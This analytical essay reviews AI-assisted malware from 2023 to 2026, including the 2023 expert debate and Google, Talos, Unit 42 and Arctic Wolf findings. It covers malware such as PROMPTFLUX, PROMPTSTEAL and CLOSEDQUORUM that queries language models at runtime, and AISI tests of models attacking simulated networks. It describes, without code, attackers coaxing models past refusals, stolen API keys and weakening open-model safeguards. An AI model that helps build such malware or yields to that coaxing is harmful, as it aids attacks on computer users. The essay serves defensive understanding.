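David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* on 14 March 2023 that there was a low risk of a less skilled attacker writing highly capable malware. They said language models could save experts time on simple tasks, because an expert could check the output. For complex malware, they thought an expert would at the time find it easier to start from scratch than to correct a model's work, but that this balance would change as models improved. They added that someone able to write highly capable malware could probably also coax a model into writing it.

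David C and Paul J's opening remark, about "incredible demonstrations" of models helping to write malware, links to Gizmodo's story on CyberArk, though they don't name the company. The link shows that British officials knew of the demonstration, but nothing in their article suggests that it changed government policy.

Experts reported mixed experiences with ChatGPT. Hutchins needed three hours to get working code, and it was in Python, which he considered impractical for most Windows malware. Shimony thought ChatGPT had saved him time. The two were doing different work, since only Hutchins wanted the model to assemble a whole program.

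The disagreement continued that month in Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*. Nathan Hamiel, a research director at Kudelski Security, agreed with the NCSC and stressed that ChatGPT could not test whether its code worked, the weakness CyberArk's validation step was meant to address. Jeffrey Wells, a partner at the risk consultancy Sigma7, called the threat "massively overhyped". He argued that attackers had little reason to use ChatGPT when so much malware was already available, and that worrying about it diverted scarce resources from more immediate threats.

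Patrick Harr, chief executive of the security company SlashNext, replied that calling ChatGPT low risk was "like putting your head in the sand". He was concerned about the longer term and called ChatGPT "only the start", so he and Wells could both have been right about the periods they had in mind. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman shared some of that concern, saying the same month that models could be used for cyberattacks now that they were getting better at writing code.

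Nearly everyone in this debate had a commercial interest in it. Hutchins accused security marketing teams of "inventing problems for the AI to solve", and Harr advised the industry to develop AI technology against AI threats. CyberArk, HYAS and Check Point gained publicity from alarming demonstrations. Reassurance was also good for business, as SentinelOne's article shows, and Wells's advice to concentrate on risk management suited a risk consultancy. These interests are a reason to want detection rates and timed comparisons, even though they don't make any of the arguments wrong. The companies mostly didn't publish such data.

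Some later evidence supported the sceptics' view of the short term. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a briefing paper from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reported no noticeable increase in detections of novel malware since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This measure would miss undetected malware, and would not show whether experienced criminals were producing the usual kinds faster.

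## Malware that calls language models in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Google's security researchers identified two families of malware that queried a language model while running, the first they had seen do so. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) names them PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. More such families followed over the next fifteen months. The attackers behind this malware may well have come up with runtime generation independently of CyberArk, but their programs show which parts of the 2023 idea they thought worth trying.

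### A program meant to rewrite itself

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other software. It opens an ordinary-looking installer as a decoy and, in the background, uses Google's Gemini API to request code that would help it get past antivirus software. One variant was meant to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour.

This is more ambitious than CyberArk's design because the model would supply new versions of the malware itself. In CyberArk's design, the model supplied separate functions, and the program that requested them stayed the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the goal a "metamorphic script", which fits the traditional definition of metamorphic malware except that an outside service does the rewriting.

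PROMPTFLUX's author hadn't reached that goal. In the samples with the original module, the function that would replace the old code was switched off, and the program only logged Gemini's answers. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, but Google judged it unable to compromise a device or a network and considered it still in development. Google reports no victims and no test of whether Gemini's rewrites worked or evaded anything.

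Hourly rewriting also has a reliability problem, because one faulty version ends the chain of rewrites. If each rewrite worked 99% of the time, the malware would have a 79% chance of still working after a day (0.99<sup>24</sup>) but only an 18% chance after a week (0.99<sup>168</sup>). CyberArk's validation step was meant to catch such faults, and Google describes no such step in PROMPTFLUX.

### Commands and code that arrive during the attack

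APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. The program is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it, the program requests short Windows commands from a language model to collect information about the computer and copy documents into one folder. It runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

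PROMPTSTEAL doesn't rewrite itself, though the model's answers may vary in wording. Its requests are fixed and the tasks are simple, so APT28 could have put the commands in the program. Leaving them out keeps scanners from finding them in the file, which is the advantage CyberArk claimed for its design. The advantage is probably small, since later samples added conventional disguises for the code. The choice of task also reduced the risk of running the answers unchecked, because gathering information about a system was the kind of task ChatGPT did best in Trend Micro's 2023 test.

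HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, is the closest match to CyberArk's design. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the malware requests C# source code from Gemini, then compiles it and runs it in memory. The delivered file therefore does not contain the function that Gemini generates. Google considers the requests harmless out of context, which supports Shimony's remark that the components of malware are often not malicious by themselves.

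However, Gemini writes only a small part of the attack. The code it writes downloads and starts another program, which can be finished malware that its author has already tested and never changes. Gemini may write the code differently each time, but Google describes no deliberate mutation. A model writes more of the attack in PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that appears in Google's 2025 list as a proof of concept. There, the model writes the scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting files, much like the example in CyberArk's post.

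Google hasn't linked HONESTCUE to any known group and reports no victims. A single account submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. The samples differed from one another in small steps, so Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that one person or a small team was working on a proof of concept, perhaps checking which versions antivirus products caught.

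A year later, a program appeared that uses language models to choose its actions. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which Cisco's threat research group Talos discovered. It queries up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and takes the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds that DeepSeek breaks ties and that the models choose from a short menu, which includes stealing data and surviving a reboot. One item on the menu, "move", had no code to carry it out.

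The models thus replace the command-and-control server, and mostly select functions already in the file. CLOSEDQUORUM's behaviour can vary from one machine to another, but it doesn't rewrite itself. Talos had no confirmation that anyone had deployed it. The publicly distributed build contained placeholders instead of working API keys, so Talos worked out the voting system by reading the program and never saw a complete run. Talos also connected the developer to posts on forums about payment-card fraud.

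Of these programs, only PROMPTSTEAL has known targets, and it makes the most modest use of a model apart from CLOSEDQUORUM's menu.

### Dependence on a provider

Hutchins objected in 2023 that such malware works only until the model's provider notices, which is roughly what happened to PROMPTFLUX. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, Google found it by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. Such code is easy to search for, although Shimony had expected the traffic it produces to look innocent because it goes to a well-known AI company. Google then disabled the assets connected with PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to train Gemini to refuse such requests.

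The malware also carried its API key. In the hourly variant, every new version had to include the same key and the instructions for the next rewrite. A scanner could look for these constant parts, however much the rest changed, unless Gemini disguised them well. The author had the program request whichever version of the Gemini model was current, so that it would keep working after older versions were retired. CyberArk's published code named one model, text-davinci-003, and would have stopped working when that model was retired.

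APT28 was less exposed to losing access to its model. Its PROMPTSTEAL malware uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, so no company can withdraw every copy. The malware reached it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks it probably used stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens, but APT28 could steal more or run the model elsewhere.

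An attacker who ran a private copy of a model would no longer depend on a provider, but the malware's traffic would no longer blend in with ordinary use of a popular service. The malware would have to contact the attacker's own server, which defenders can block like any other command-and-control server. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in Google's group, was more worried about safeguards. He told Axios that Google could add protections to Gemini, but that hackers who downloaded open models might be able to weaken those models' safeguards.

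CLOSEDQUORUM uses four model providers. Fetterman told Decipher that this makes the program more likely to get a decision when one model refuses or doesn't respond. If all four fail, it waits and tries again. A ban by one company would therefore not stop it, but it still needs at least one commercial API. Contacting several also makes it more conspicuous. Talos advises defenders to look for a program that contacts several of these services while also doing something suspicious, such as injecting code into another program. This test is narrower than Shimony's advice to investigate unexpected contact with OpenAI.

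QUIETVAULT, another program on Google's 2025 list, steals developers' login credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets, so it needs no AI account of its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed it in real operations. The method fails on computers without such tools, but many software developers now have them.

Attackers who do need accounts can buy stolen ones. By early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting a thriving black market in API keys, many taken from poorly secured open-source AI software. Hutchins's objection is still strong for malware that relies on one key from one company, but weaker when the attacker has a supply of stolen keys or can switch models.

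### How common it is, and how often defenders catch it

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) has the most reassuring figures. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from the company's customers' computers. It found twelve, all of which had raised alerts. Most of the others were proofs of concept, files that organisations had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

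The criteria for inclusion were so broad that a cryptocurrency miner qualified if it had "ChatGPT" in its filename. Eight of the twelve files on Unit 42's final list (seven according to the study's text) are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a language model probably helped write. The most widespread of the others was a fake recipe-finding app, found at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the twelve as calling a model while running. It says AI changes how malware is written, not how it executes, which may be right about these files but doesn't apply to runtime generation.

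The records are also older than the title suggests. Those from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, the month when Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. HONESTCUE and CLOSEDQUORUM became known later.

A perfect score on twelve files is limited evidence of a high detection rate. If the files were independent, a product that missed 22% of such malware would still catch all twelve about one time in twenty (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05). But the FunkSec versions share most of their code, and the twelve files come from only five separate families. If each family is counted once, a product that missed 45% would have about the same chance of a perfect score (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05).

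A larger problem is that a security company can't use its records to count malware it doesn't know about. Unit 42 began with files that somebody had already found and linked to AI, some of them from Palo Alto's own analysis service. Unit 42 also searched by file hash, which would miss each new version of a program that rewrote itself, so the method is particularly bad at counting polymorphic malware.

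Arctic Wolf, another security company, examined 22,331 files from malware repositories, covering February 2025 to February 2026. It reports that signature-based antivirus products did not detect 39% of them at the time of collection. About 8% of all the files, or roughly 1,800, showed signs of calling a language model while running. Most of that use was primitive, such as making up names or writing messages.

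Arctic Wolf selected the files with pattern-matching rules that look for traces of AI. The rule with the most matches, 30% of them, looked for emoji in Windows batch scripts. People put emoji in scripts without AI's help, and repositories also receive harmless files. Arctic Wolf doesn't explain how it established that the undetected files were malicious. Its analysts examined 92 scripts by hand. Some of the files in the wider collection could not run because they tried to load components that don't exist, so an antivirus product that ignored them hasn't necessarily failed.

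Arctic Wolf also didn't compare these files with a similar collection of newly submitted malware written by people. New malware often has few detections whoever wrote it, so the 39% can't show that AI made these files harder to recognise.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Arctic Wolf's percentage covers signature detection of files in repositories at one moment, while Unit 42's covers files that reached customers' computers, where a product could also use behavioural detection and send a file to a sandbox. The same file could go undetected in the first study and raise an alert in the second. In Arctic Wolf's own laboratory tests, its products blocked most samples before they ran and detected suspicious behaviour from others, though the company gives no exact rates.

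This is close to what Hutchins and Trend Micro expected in 2023, namely that new code would get past signature detection more easily than behavioural detection. But neither study measures how often code generated at runtime gets past either kind of detection.

### What the models can now do

Hutchins's complaint that ChatGPT couldn't assemble a complex program is out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well advanced models can attack simulated company networks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

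By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The five hours in the title can't be typical, since the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

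The models were told to take control of the fictional company's research systems, but not how to do it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They did this for hours without human help, whereas the ChatGPT of 2023 couldn't test its own code.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

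- AISI disabled the safeguards that a public user would face.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to an attack.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The simulated network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

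The result still matters for uplift because a model that needs only a goal removes much of the work that ChatGPT left to beginners in 2023. The NCSC's David C and Paul J had expected the balance to shift as models improved, and it has. How much this helps beginners in practice is less certain. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that most attackers could talk models into complying, but that their results depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices had limited success producing malicious tools, while advanced users got sophisticated results.

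Zero Energy provides no such evidence about polymorphism. AISI tested whether a model could break into a network, which a model can do with tools that never change. It did not test whether malware could change its code from copy to copy or whether the changes would defeat a scanner. Better models would probably write fewer faulty functions for a program like CyberArk's. That would make its validation step less important but would not hide what the functions do.
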